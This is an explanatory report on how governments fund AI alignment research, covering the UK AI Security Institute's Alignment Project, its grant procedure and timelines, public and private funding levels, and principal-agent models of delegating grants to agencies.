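# Public grants for AI alignment research: running them in government or delegating them to agencies, contractors and foundations

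## Public grants for alignment research and who can run them

Public grants for AI alignment research are government payments to universities, charities and companies for technical work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend and stay under human oversight. The sponsor ministry, which supplies the money and answers for it to parliament, can run the grants with its own staff or pass some or most of the work to an intermediary, which may be a public agency, a contractor or a charity. Governments have made this choice for decades in other sciences but only recently in alignment, where the early programmes are run in quite different ways.

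### What the money pays for, and why it is public

Two projects illustrate the range. Both appear in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and received money from the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI, a government unit, set up in 2025 with public and private partners. In the first, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system named Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should lower the risk that it deceives anyone or pursues hidden goals.

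In the second project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of rules, incentives and information to AI, without building a new AI system. They model how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time. They also study "memory design", in which a developer makes an AI system remember or forget. This may offer ways to shape the system's behaviour that do not exist in dealings between people.

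OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, offers two reasons for taxpayers to fund alignment research even though AI companies employ their own alignment researchers. First, companies have an advantage in work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of research, including theory. Second, if today's dominant methods fail on more capable systems, research that never relied on those methods becomes more valuable. OpenAI has an interest in making this case, since it benefits from other people's research and from its association with a public fund. But it was also conceding a limit of its own laboratories, and the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

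The UK government's reasons were more political. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), ministers cited national security and trust, and described a lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, added that the field was under-resourced. The argument about scarce money has become outdated faster than the others.

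### Public and private money in 2026

The Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to *The Alignment Project* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). That is a large sum for public alignment grants, though part of it is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI first promised a second round for the summer of 2026 but later said a similar programme that year was unlikely. It still expects to run other academic grants.

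AISI's general budget supports the fund. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's sponsor ministry, planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced a further £120 million without stating over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). These sums also pay for AISI's own staff and its testing of AI models, so they are only an upper limit on its grants. DSIT planned £220 million in 2026/27 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British funder of AI safety work, but that covers all of ARIA's fields.

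Private giving is now much larger. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, nearly ten times everything the Alignment Project has awarded, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. At that rate, the Treasury's extra £120 million is about $160 million, the amount Coefficient Giving gave to one new organisation, Resolution.

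Other donors are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) put Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, at up to $100 million for the year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $30–40 million in a typical year. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over a year across all its causes (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). None of these figures isolates alignment research, so they can't support a precise ratio of public to private money, but private funding would still be larger after any reasonable correction. A ministry that enters this field in 2026 will be a minority funder, and its case for entering has to rest more on what it funds and how well it chooses than on how much it spends.

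### Grants, gifts and contracts

Under the UK government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 015* (2021), the rulebook for grants by British departments and their agencies, a grant is essentially a payment for a purpose the funder wants furthered, with no direct economic benefit to the funder in return. Grants differ from gifts because they rest on legislation and carry conditions, and the funder can usually recover the money if it is misused. They also differ from public procurement, which means buying goods, services or works. The Scottish Government's *Grant funding and procured goods and services contracts* describes grants as ideal for research and development, and as free of value added tax. A ministry that wants a particular test of a particular model by March should buy it, but a grant fits better if the ministry wants Bergemann and Morris to find out whether memory design is useful,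 because it cannot specify the product in advance.

In practice, a grant can look much like a contract. AISI's alignment grants have milestones, deliverables and monthly payments. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a royalty-free worldwide licence to use it. British subsidy rules can also apply to recipients that sell goods or services on a market. AISI warned such applicants that they might be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 in this kind of support over three financial years. The fund therefore offered companies a separate route, in which private backers could invest in exchange for shares.

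Delegation often involves both procurement and grants. A ministry that hires a firm to manage its grants is buying a service, so it must follow procurement rules, but the money that reaches the researchers is still grant money. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that procurement rules bind only public "contracting authorities". A private intermediary may therefore be able to buy computing or office services with less formality than the ministry could, unless public funding or control makes it a contracting authority too.

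### One grant from budget to closure

The Alignment Project's first round makes a convenient specimen, because AISI published both its procedure and its answers to applicants' questions.

The budget is the part of a grant programme that a ministry can delegate least. Parliament votes the money to the ministry, whose accounting officer, usually its permanent head, answers to Parliament for its use. The ministry can still hand over the money in bulk. British departments do this through grant-in-aid, a general allocation that a public body may spend on both its own running costs and grants to others. The body's most senior executive then normally becomes an accounting officer too. Contractors and charities have no such officer under the standard, so when one of them mismanages public money, the ministry has to answer for it.

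The next step is to choose the research topics. A ministry can set the broad aim, such as "mitigations for risks from misaligned AI systems", and let others list the topics. AISI wrote its own list of priority areas with guidance from a board of outside scientists, and remained open to good ideas outside the list. Choosing topics probably matters more than any later stage except selecting proposals, since researchers write their proposals to fit the published topics.

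The next step is the call, a public invitation to apply. British departments must justify any grant they award without a competition, for instance by showing that the need is extremely urgent or that only one organisation can do the work. AISI's call ran from 30 July to 10 September 2025. AISI answered questions in a public document instead of by private email so that no applicant gained an advantage. This work is clerical, and a ministry loses little by delegating it.

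Applicants first sent the AI Security Institute (AISI) an expression of interest, a short outline, which staff checked for eligibility and then scored on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving a full proposal with a research sponsor, an AISI expert assigned to them. To avoid "advocacy bias", AISI kept the sponsors off the panel that judged the proposals, as it explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A separate selection board made the final decisions. A ministry can delegate the reviewing and keep the final decisions, but it has delegated fully only when someone else also chooses what the state pays for.

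The grant becomes binding when the agreement is signed. DSIT used a standard text that recipients could not negotiate, and the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gave them a week to sign. The agreement is with the researcher's institution, so it ends if the researcher moves to another university. Whoever signs for the funder can legally enforce the conditions. When an agency or a charity signs, the ministry has to work through its own agreement with that intermediary, which should already include the conditions the ministry cares about.

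Recipients received payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones. AISI considered a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. This protects public money but is hard on small teams, which must cover salaries before the money arrives. An intermediary with its own reserves could pay teams sooner if the ministry allowed it, but someone would still have to reconcile the payments with recipients' spending at the end of each year.

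Monitoring typically meant a monthly call with the research sponsor, plus financial and other measures that the two sides had agreed. A payments clerk can confirm that a report has arrived, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether a negative result is a good one. Monitoring is therefore awkward for a ministry to keep if it has delegated selection, because the people who understood the proposal work elsewhere.

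At the end of a project, the recipient submits a final report, and the funder checks whether the project has met the agreed outcomes. If a project cannot finish, a formal review follows, and the funder may stop the money or ask for part of it back. Under the British standard, the official in charge of a grant also decides each year whether to continue it, change its size, redefine its aims or end it. An intermediary can make such decisions for single projects, but the ministry decides whether the whole programme gets another round, because that is a budget question.

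### Five ways to run the grants

In the direct model, staff inside a ministry write the call, choose the projects and sign the grants. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of DSIT. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, which the institute ran alone. Under its terms, grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000.

An arm's-length agency, such as ARIA, is a public body with its own board and legal status, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pays teams in fields such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified. ARIA's *Funded projects* introduces these teams. The European Commission creates a related type of body, the executive agency, to run parts of EU programmes under its supervision.

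A ministry can hire a contracted manager, an outside organisation that runs the programme while the ministry remains the funder. German federal ministries have long used project management agencies, or Projektträger, for this. A ministry can also have an independent charity run the programme. Such a charity has its own purposes and trustees and would exist without the ministry's money. Canada did this when its AI Safety Institute (CAISI) turned to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run research grants.

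The fifth model, the pooled fund, is a single call for proposals that public and private funders pay for jointly. One example is the Alignment Project, whose backers, according to the AI Security Institute, include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several foundations. This model can overlap with the other four because it is defined by who provides the money, while they are defined by who does the work. In the Alignment Project, the institute, a unit inside a ministry, did most of the work with its own and other funders' money.

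### Capture, the expertise gap and slowness

Three problems recur under every model, to varying degrees. Capture occurs when a funder comes to serve a group it deals with, such as applicants, donors, AI companies or its own staff, instead of the public. The risk is immediate in alignment research because the companies whose systems it concerns also give money and employ many of the experts. OpenAI promised that its gift to the Alignment Project would not influence the selection process, which suggests that people worried it might.

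The expertise gap is the difference between what a funder's staff know and what they need to know to choose grants well. An official may be able to audit LawZero's budget but not to judge whether its checking component can work. Money alone does not close the gap. Coefficient Giving has more than $1 billion to commit this year, but it named staff time as its main constraint.

The speed of grantmaking is usually measured by time to grant, the period from a call's closing date to the signed agreement. The Alignment Project's schedule allowed nine to eleven weeks. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, but it did not have to run an open competition or answer to a parliament.

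## Why governments delegate research funding, and when it pays

Ministries usually delegate because they lack expertise. Economists and political scientists analyse such arrangements with principal–agent theory, in which a principal gives one resource, such as money, to an agent who has another, such as skill, and who then acts on the principal's behalf. The theory assumes that both pursue their own interests and that the agent knows things the principal doesn't. Before the deal, the principal cannot tell which candidate would do the job best, which economists call adverse selection. Afterwards, the principal cannot tell whether the agent is trying hard, which they call moral hazard.

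Guston wrote in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996) that "the problem of science policy is the problem of delegation". He wanted to know how non-scientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided. He saw the relationship as running in both directions, not as scientists taking orders. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) adds that principals can also fail their agents. A ministry that promises five years of funding and stops after two breaks its agreement, just as a laboratory does when it spends its grant on something else.

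### The agency between the ministry and the scientists

Most governments put a research council or funding agency between themselves and the scientists. Braun (1993), in *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies*, compared such agencies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and argued that a theory covering only the government and the agency leaves out the people who receive the grants. An agency needs the ministry for its budget, but it also needs scientists to write proposals, review them and sit on panels. Without good applicants, it has no good research to show the ministry.

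Scientists can come to steer the agency without anyone behaving badly. The ministry sets a broad aim, and the agency's staff ask leading scientists for promising topics, who naturally name ones close to their own work. Colleagues with similar training then score the proposals, and the winners review the next round. This happens quickly in a field as small as alignment, because the same few hundred people supply the applicants, the reviewers and the staff. Braun called the relationship between the agency and scientists "almost symbiotic", and the agency a "double-edged sword" for policy-makers. Scientists accept a political research programme more readily when it comes from an agency close to them, but compromise and coalition-building inside that agency then shape the policy.

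The ministry can also exert too much control over a research council. According to Braun and Guston, scientists had the upper hand over the councils in the decades after the Second World War, and by 2003 politicians were gaining it. They expected neither situation to last, because a council that serves only scientists provokes the ministry into tighter control, and one that serves only the ministry loses the scientists' cooperation. They also describe a study of the Norwegian Research Council in which the users of research had become a fourth party, and the council's divisions behaved differently depending on their contacts with those users. For alignment research, the obvious users are AI companies.

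The relationship between governments and scientists is unstable even without an agency between them, as van der Meulen showed in *Science policies as principal-agent games* (1998). In his game, a ministry can trust scientists or monitor them, and scientists can comply with its aims or follow their own. If the two sides meet only once, no pair of choices is stable. When the ministry trusts scientists, they gain by following their own aims. The ministry then gains by monitoring them, which makes complying the better choice for scientists. But monitoring scientists who comply wastes money, so the ministry goes back to trusting them.

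Cooperation between government and scientists can last if they expect to deal with each other for years. Van der Meulen named four things that help: a funding agency that balances the two sides, peer review that both find useful, agreement on goals, and competition among the scientists. Alignment researchers compete, but they still disagree about which problems matter most.

Some evidence suggests that cooperation holds in practice. *Principals, agents and contracts* (Caswill, 2003) examined awards by nine public funders in six countries and by one supranational funder. The funders rarely monitored their contracts, yet scientists seldom abused this freedom. Scientists wanted the next grant, and the funders' scientific staff were keen to give them room. But an exploratory study of contracts like this one would detect neglect more easily than drift, a gap between what the ministry wants funded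 and what the intermediary funds.

### A simple model of the choice

Delegating research funding lets a government draw on knowledge it lacks, but the funding decisions may drift from its goals. A model that the economist Bengt Holmström developed in the 1970s and 1980s can be used to weigh these two effects. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the model's standard form, which is easy to apply to research funding.

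In a simple model, research directions are points on a line, ranging from theory that may take a decade to prove useful to tests of AI models already on sale. The money would do the most good at one point on this line. The ministry knows only that this point is equally likely to be anywhere between −R and R, so a larger R means the ministry is more uncertain. The loss from funding a direction is the square of its distance from the best one, so an error of 20 is four times as bad as an error of 10.

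A ministry that does not know the best point should fund the midpoint, 0. Its average loss is then the average of x² between −R and R, which is R²/3. An agency that knows the best point, but whose staff or scientists lean to one side, funds a point at a distance b from it, so its loss is always b². Delegation therefore gives a smaller average loss when b is less than R/√3, or about 0.58R.

Suppose R is 30 and b is 10. The ministry's loss is 900/3 = 300 if it runs the fund itself and 100 if it delegates, so it should delegate. Now suppose the ministry hires experts who can place the best point to within 10 on either side of their estimate. R falls to 10 and the ministry's loss from running the fund falls to about 33, so it should run the fund itself. The agency still knows more, but its lean adds more to the loss than its extra knowledge removes. The experts could be much less precise, because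 with b at 10, running the fund directly gives the smaller loss whenever R is below about 17.

If the experts leave, as AISI's alignment team has, R goes back to 30 and the ranking reverses, even though the agency hasn't changed. Experts can resign within weeks, while a new agency may take years to set up. A ministry should therefore base this comparison on the expertise it can expect to keep, which may be much less than it has when it decides.

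The ministry might instead keep the decision and ask the agency for advice. But an agency with a known lean will exaggerate, and the ministry will discount what it hears. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, restate a classic result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel: such an adviser can credibly report only a rough range. With R at 30 and a lean of 10 towards the positive end, the agency can credibly tell the ministry only whether the best point lies below or above −20. The ministry then funds −25 or 5, and its average loss is 175. That is much better than 300 but worse than the 100 it would lose by letting the agency decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved a more general version: delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also found that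 keeping a veto, as ministries like to do, usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

Limits that the ministry sets in advance work better than a veto. In Holmström's model the ideal limit is a ceiling that lets the agency choose any point up to R − b, here 20. By a formula in Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, the ceiling reduces the loss from 100 to about 78. It also makes delegation worthwhile for any lean smaller than R, instead of only those below 0.58R. In a real programme the ceiling might be a cap on the share of the budget that goes to one method.

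Liang mainly studies a minister who can reach an informed person only through an uninformed intermediary. A ministry is in a similar position when its agency learns from scientists which research is promising. If the agency leans the same way as the scientists but less strongly, the ministry can still reduce its loss to 78, because the ministry and the agency both want to restrain the scientists and the ministry only has to add its ceiling. But if the scientists lean by 10 in one direction and the agency by 5 in the other, the agency restrains them too much and the ministry's loss rises to 100. A ministry should therefore prefer an intermediary that shares some of the scientists' enthusiasms to one that is suspicious of them.

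### When the agency is ignorant too

Alignment is so young that nobody can see the best direction clearly. Suppose the agency's staff can place the best point only to within 15 on either side of their estimate. This uncertainty adds 15²/3 = 75 to the loss of 100 from their lean, for a total of 175. The agency still does better than a ministry with R at 30, but worse than one whose experts have cut R to 20, which has a loss of 133. Once the agency's margin of error reaches about 24.5, even the ministry without experts does as well by funding the midpoint. An agency with any lean should never get the job if it knows no more than the ministry. The comparison therefore depends on how much more the agency knows than the ministry.

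Ball and Gao (2024) found in *Benefiting from bias* that when an agent has to work to learn the facts, a slightly biased agent can serve the principal better than an unbiased one. A programme manager with a hunch about a field, for example, may do the reading that a neutral official would skip. Anesi and Seidmann found that, of two equally biased agents, the principal sometimes does better with the less expert one, because an agent who cannot tell two situations apart cannot exploit the difference. This would be hard to use in practice, since the ministry would have to know exactly which situations the agency could not tell apart.

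*Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) also found that when bureaucratic capacity is low, bureaucrats have less reason to comply with politicians' requests, and the usual principles of delegation stop working. This is a reason not to judge a new agency by what an established one can do.

### Adding the running costs

A ministry needs to express these losses in money to compare them with running costs. If, purely for illustration, every 100 points of loss waste £1 million of research in a £20 million programme, a ministry without experts wastes £3 million, the fully informed agency £1 million, and a ministry with good experts about £0.33 million. The ministry without experts would therefore gain from delegating even if it paid the agency up to £2 million more than it spends on running the fund itself. But a ministry with good experts wastes only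 about £0.67 million less than the agency, which would not pay for many senior AI researchers. On these figures, a small programme could easily be better off with an agency, despite the agency's bias.

The expert unit's advantage over the agency grows with the size of the programme, reaching more than £3 million for a £100 million programme, while the number of experts needed to choose a direction hardly changes. A small programme can get a similar benefit by sharing experts with other work. A unit that already employs alignment researchers can use them for its grants too, and an agency that runs programmes for several ministries can spread its staff across all of them. Delegation still leaves the ministry with costs of its own, because it has to write the agreement with the agency and employ someone able to notice when the results look wrong.

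### Credible commitment and its price

Even a ministry with excellent experts might want to delegate, partly because a minister can promise not to cancel a programme but cannot bind the next minister. Suppose a programme needs five years to produce anything, and the minister changes twice in that time. If each new minister has a one-in-four chance of cancelling it, its chance of surviving is only 56%. A good researcher who is thinking of moving into alignment knows this, and may stay in a field with steadier funding. Handing the programme to an arm's-length agency with a multi-year budget makes a promise of continued funding more believable.

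Western European states have handed many powers to bodies that elected politicians don't directly control, such as central banks and regulators, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for doing so, efficiency and credibility, which lead to different choices of delegate. For efficiency, a minister wants an agency whose preferences are close to the minister's own. For credibility, the agency has to be able to resist the minister, because one that always agrees with whoever is in office can't protect a policy from political change. In practice, politicians seem reluctant to give up control. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European law to separate the two reasons for giving powers to the European Commission. To his surprise, legal constraints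 on the Commission were in general more common where credibility was the reason.

Delegation also has limited credibility as a commitment, because governments can reverse it. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) describes elected officials who challenged the legitimacy of independent bodies and sometimes tried to reverse the delegation. An agency's legal status makes a programme harder to cancel, because the minister may have to change a law or fight a board in public. But an agency whose budget comes up for renewal every few years has much less protection than its statute suggests.

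Delegation that commits a government to a programme also weakens accountability. Rules that prevent a minister from stopping a good programme on a whim also make it hard for the next minister to stop a bad one, and voters have nobody to punish for it. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, modelled politicians who can decide a policy themselves or leave it to an expert bureaucrat, and found conditions under which delegation gives them plausible deniability. A minister might delegate alignment grants because the agency will choose better or because it will take the blame, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, treats accountability as a problem of institutional design. For a research fund, the design could include a published aim, public reasons for each award, and a fixed date at which parliament decides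 whether to continue.

### Objections to the theory

The model assumes that the ministry knows what it wants but not how to get it. In alignment, a ministry often knows neither. The Alignment Project's aim, for example, is too broad to be a single point on the model's line. An agency that turns such an aim into topics helps to set the goal, so b measures the agency's distance from a target that nobody had fixed beforehand.

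Representing policies as points on a single line is also too simple. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) examined which assumptions the results in this literature depend on, and found that surprisingly many require uncertainty to be the same for every policy. In the model above, an agency that learns one number has all the relevant information. In research, an expert may know a great deal about mathematical proofs of software safety and almost nothing about training methods, so a ministry could sensibly delegate one part of a programme and keep another.

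The agency's bias, b, is also hard to measure. A ministry that cannot see which research direction is best cannot tell a biased agency from an unlucky one, and the ministries with the most to gain from delegating are the least able to check. Publication counts help little because they measure how much researchers produce, not whether the agency chose the right topics. Van der Meulen (1997), in *The Use of S&T Indicators in Science Policy*, warned that people easily claim that new indicators are relevant without real insight into how policy works.

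Uncertainty about b raises the average loss. If the lean is equally likely to be 0 or 20, it averages 10, but the average loss is 200, compared with 100 for a known lean of 10, because the loss depends on the square. If the agency is equally likely to lean by 20 in either direction, its average lean is zero but its loss is 400, more than the ministry's own 300. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, studied a principal who faces this uncertainty, cannot pay the agent to behave, and can only decide how much discretion to give. An intermediary with a long public record of grants has an advantage over a new one with the same average lean, because its lean is easier to estimate.

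Trust and repeated dealings matter as well, but the theory only partly accounts for them. Alonso and Matouschek assume that the principal can always overrule the agent, so the agent's authority is "loaned, not owned". A principal who cares enough about the future will refrain from overruling the agent now in order to get honest proposals later. Often the best arrangement is for the principal to approve proposals up to a certain size without question and decide larger ones itself. But in their model, the principal lives for ever and meets a new agent in each period. In government, the minister often leaves after two years while the agency's staff stay, so the side that has to show restraint has less reason to care about the future.

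Some scholars doubt that the problem can be solved. According to Braun (2003), in *Lasting tensions in research policy-making*, governments first relied on blind delegation (giving scientists money and leaving them to it) and incentives, and more recently turned to contracts and networks. He judged that research had come closer to society's needs but that the tension between steering scientists and leaving them free remained. If expertise were the only reason to delegate, Stiglitz asks in *Delegating for Trust*, why wouldn't the US Congress simply build up its own? He suggests that legislators also delegate to gain trust. A ministry could likewise hire its own alignment researchers, but it may still delegate partly because applicants and the public trust an agency's choices more than a minister's.

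Elizabeth Shove, the most radical critic, studied British, EU and European Science Foundation programmes in *Principals, agents and research programmes* (2003) and argued that principal–agent theory cannot capture their cumulative and collective effects. Researchers moved between programmes, used them for their own ends and built networks that no funder had planned. Braun and Guston replied that the theory can explain this, because a principal with many agents benefits only if the agents compete, and these were cooperating. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the ministry's position any easier. Having several principals strengthens the agent, and an alignment researcher in 2026 can choose among several funders richer than any ministry. The researcher can take the public grant for work that fits the call, pay for the rest with private money, and do much the same research as before.

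## The UK AI Security Institute: a government unit that ran its own fund

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been the fullest trial of running alignment research grants directly in government. In 2025 it employed a team of alignment researchers, which most ministries lack, and used them to run a fund called the Alignment Project. By August 2026 the fund had lapsed, and several of the researchers had left to start their own organisation.

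### Experts inside a ministry

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 and placed it in DSIT as a directorate, an ordinary subdivision of a ministry. A directorate has no board and no legal identity of its own. Ministers can change its budget, leaders or purpose without passing a law, and its grants are legally the ministry's. But it sits close to decision-makers. AISI's job advertisement *Strategy Lead* describes a strategy unit that explains the institute's technical work to ministers and tries to keep their backing. An arm's-length agency would also have a board and a statute to help with this.

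Hiring was harder for AISI than getting ministers' attention. It was competing with AI companies for candidates who expect to start work about a week after applying, but the law normally requires the civil service to fill posts by fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI raised the problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment and may allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

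The solution was a "class approval", in which the Commission agreed in advance to a type of role and a way of recruiting for it, including several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then appoint a small number of people within those limits, and it reported regularly on whom it had hired. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these reports gave the Commission enough confidence to raise DSIT's allowance and offer other organisations the same arrangement.

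AISI hired its Head of Alignment this way. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the post at Pay Band 2, the grade of a director. The same list shows that the Head of Testing had approval for 24 months. DSIT said in its *Response* to questions about such appointments that many of the appointees were technical staff on short terms at AISI, with skills the civil service lacked.

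The exceptions let AISI hire almost as fast as a company, but not pay as well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers. By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. This is strong evidence that a ministry can close the expertise gap if it is determined to and its regulator is willing to help.

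AISI is weaker evidence that a ministry can keep the expertise gap closed. Someone whose 24-month term began in April 2025 will leave in April 2027 unless AISI renews it, seven months before the end of a two-year project that started in November 2025. A ministry that relies on temporary experts to choose projects should expect some of those experts to leave before the results come in, even if nobody resigns.

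### Two smaller schemes first

AISI's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, paid for research on protecting services such as healthcare, finance and energy from failures as AI spreads through them, rather than for alignment research. The call ran for six weeks and closed on 26 November 2024, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024). AISI chose 20 projects and gave each a "seed grant" of up to £200,000, as it announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

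For this scheme AISI worked with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, through its engineering and physical sciences council. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) assigns monitoring and evaluation of the projects to AISI and mentions a possible second phase of funding for successful teams. A new unit had obvious reasons to want such a partner, since a research council runs funding calls all year and already has the forms, systems and routines for them.

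AISI ran the second scheme, the Challenge Fund, alone. It opened on 5 March 2025, a little over three months after the systemic call had closed, and covered misuse, cyber-attacks and weak safeguards as well as failures in critical systems. AISI's *Grants* sets out a timetable of about ten weeks at most. Applicants would hear within two to four weeks whether AISI had shortlisted them, spend about two weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, and get a decision within four weeks of submitting the full version.

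The two schemes show that a unit inside a ministry could go from sharing a scheme to running one within months. They can't show whether a research council or a ministry unit manages grants better, because they also differed in subject and AISI had learned from the first before it designed the second. The Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025, reused most of the Challenge Fund's procedure, including the short outline, the research sponsor, the full application and the monthly payments. The largest grant rose from £200,000 to £1 million. AISI also encouraged people it had turned down in the two earlier schemes to apply to the new fund.

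### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported when it announced the awards that the Alignment Project had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI had no earlier round to forecast from and may not have expected so many. Applicants had until 10 September to send their outlines, and AISI promised them an answer on 17 September. To meet that date, its staff would have had to check and score about 160 outlines every working day.

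After colleagues had checked eligibility, research sponsors scored the outlines. An outline had to pass on all five criteria, so even a brilliant idea would fail if the team seemed unable to deliver it. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. The assessment panel and the selection board then chose 60 of them.

AISI's rule that kept sponsors off the final panel was sensible, but about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the outline stage, where the sponsors were the judges. The independent panel rejected only 41. Some of the 700 will have failed on eligibility, but the preferences of AISI's own researchers probably still shaped the portfolio more than the panel did.

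The AI Security Institute had good reason to judge applications quickly at the first stage. Employing people who know the subject lets a ministry do this, and 800 full proposals would have wasted a great deal of other people's time. But outsiders had no way to check the judgements, and the Institute gave no individual feedback to applicants it turned down at that stage.

AISI was at least open about its preferences. In a series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, it wrote that it had deliberately chosen research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. An agency without its own researchers would have found this difficult, because it would have had to ask the community what was promising. Having its own experts gave AISI some protection against capture by applicants, but it also made the interests of a small staff matter more.

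In the second stage, each shortlisted team worked with its sponsor on the budget, the plan and the "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the research was supposed to make AI safer. The panel then scored the finished proposals. Other funders in the coalition could also score them by their own criteria, so AISI ran the process but did not control every award.

A project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford shows what the fund's reviewers had to judge. It concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Silverstein and Ganguli's method, Energy Conserving Descent, is meant to follow a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale, try changing one component of the transformer (the standard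 design for language models), and see whether they can steer training towards aligned solutions. Reviewers needed some knowledge of both physics and practical model training to score the project's feasibility. They also had to score its relevance, which depends on whether predictable training would make models safer, and experts disagree about that.

### When grantees heard, and when they could be paid

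The dates below come from AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the instructions on the fund's website.

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July 2025 |
| Outlines due | 10 September |
| Shortlist | 17 September |
| Full proposals due | 15 October |
| Decisions | 5–19 November |
| Grantee signs the agreement | within a week of receiving it |
| Project starts | within two weeks of signing |
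| Payment | monthly, after the work |

AISI announced the 60 awards on 20 February 2026, 23 weeks after the call closed and more than 13 weeks after the last planned decision date. The announcement does not give the dates when AISI notified grantees or first paid them, and a public announcement can come months after grantees are notified. The time to grant was therefore probably between the planned nine to eleven weeks and about 23 weeks, which is too wide a range to judge whether the fund was fast or slow.

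An outside post suggests the awards came somewhat late. Shortly after the launch, Alex HT wrote in *Alex HT's Shortform* that the project was looking to distribute its £15 million within six months, that is, by the end of January 2026. The February announcement also introduced six new partners and £12 million in additional funding. Talks with the partners could have delayed the awards, only the publicity, or neither. AISI gave no explanation.

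Even if the round had run on schedule, teams would have had to wait for cash. A team that received its agreement on 5 November and used the full time allowed for each step would have signed on 12 November, started on 26 November and finished its first month of work on 26 December. The AI Security Institute paid in arrears, so the first payment could not have come before the very end of the year, more than 15 weeks after the call closed. A team that heard on 19 November would have waited until at least 10 January. Time to grant is measured only up to the signature, so it leaves out the wait between signing and payment.

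### The terms that came with government money

The Alignment Project generally recommended that projects last six to 24 months, with a year as the default, but it recommended four to six months for projects that AISI itself funded. How far ahead a team could plan therefore depended on which member of the coalition funded its proposal.

Four to six months is little time for research that requires hiring. At AISI's webinar in August 2025, one applicant said that starting within two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit, and that any delay in hiring would leave less of the project for research. Another asked whether it made sense to budget for postdoctoral researchers. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment time in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone. It would also pay for PhD students, but only for their work on the project.

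The projects were probably short because of annual budgets. British departments get their money by financial year, which ends on 31 March, and can carry only limited amounts into the next. A four-month project that began on 26 November would have ended on 26 March, five days before the financial year closed.

The rest of the evidence fits less well. A six-month project would have run into late May, two months after the financial year ended. AISI also told applicants that four to six months was not a strict limit. In its answers to them, it linked project timing to the financial year only when it offered to accommodate teams that needed to start in March 2026 or in a later financial year. DSIT had also already planned the institute's budget up to 2029/30. The year-end may well have influenced the four-month figure, but AISI did not give it as a reason.

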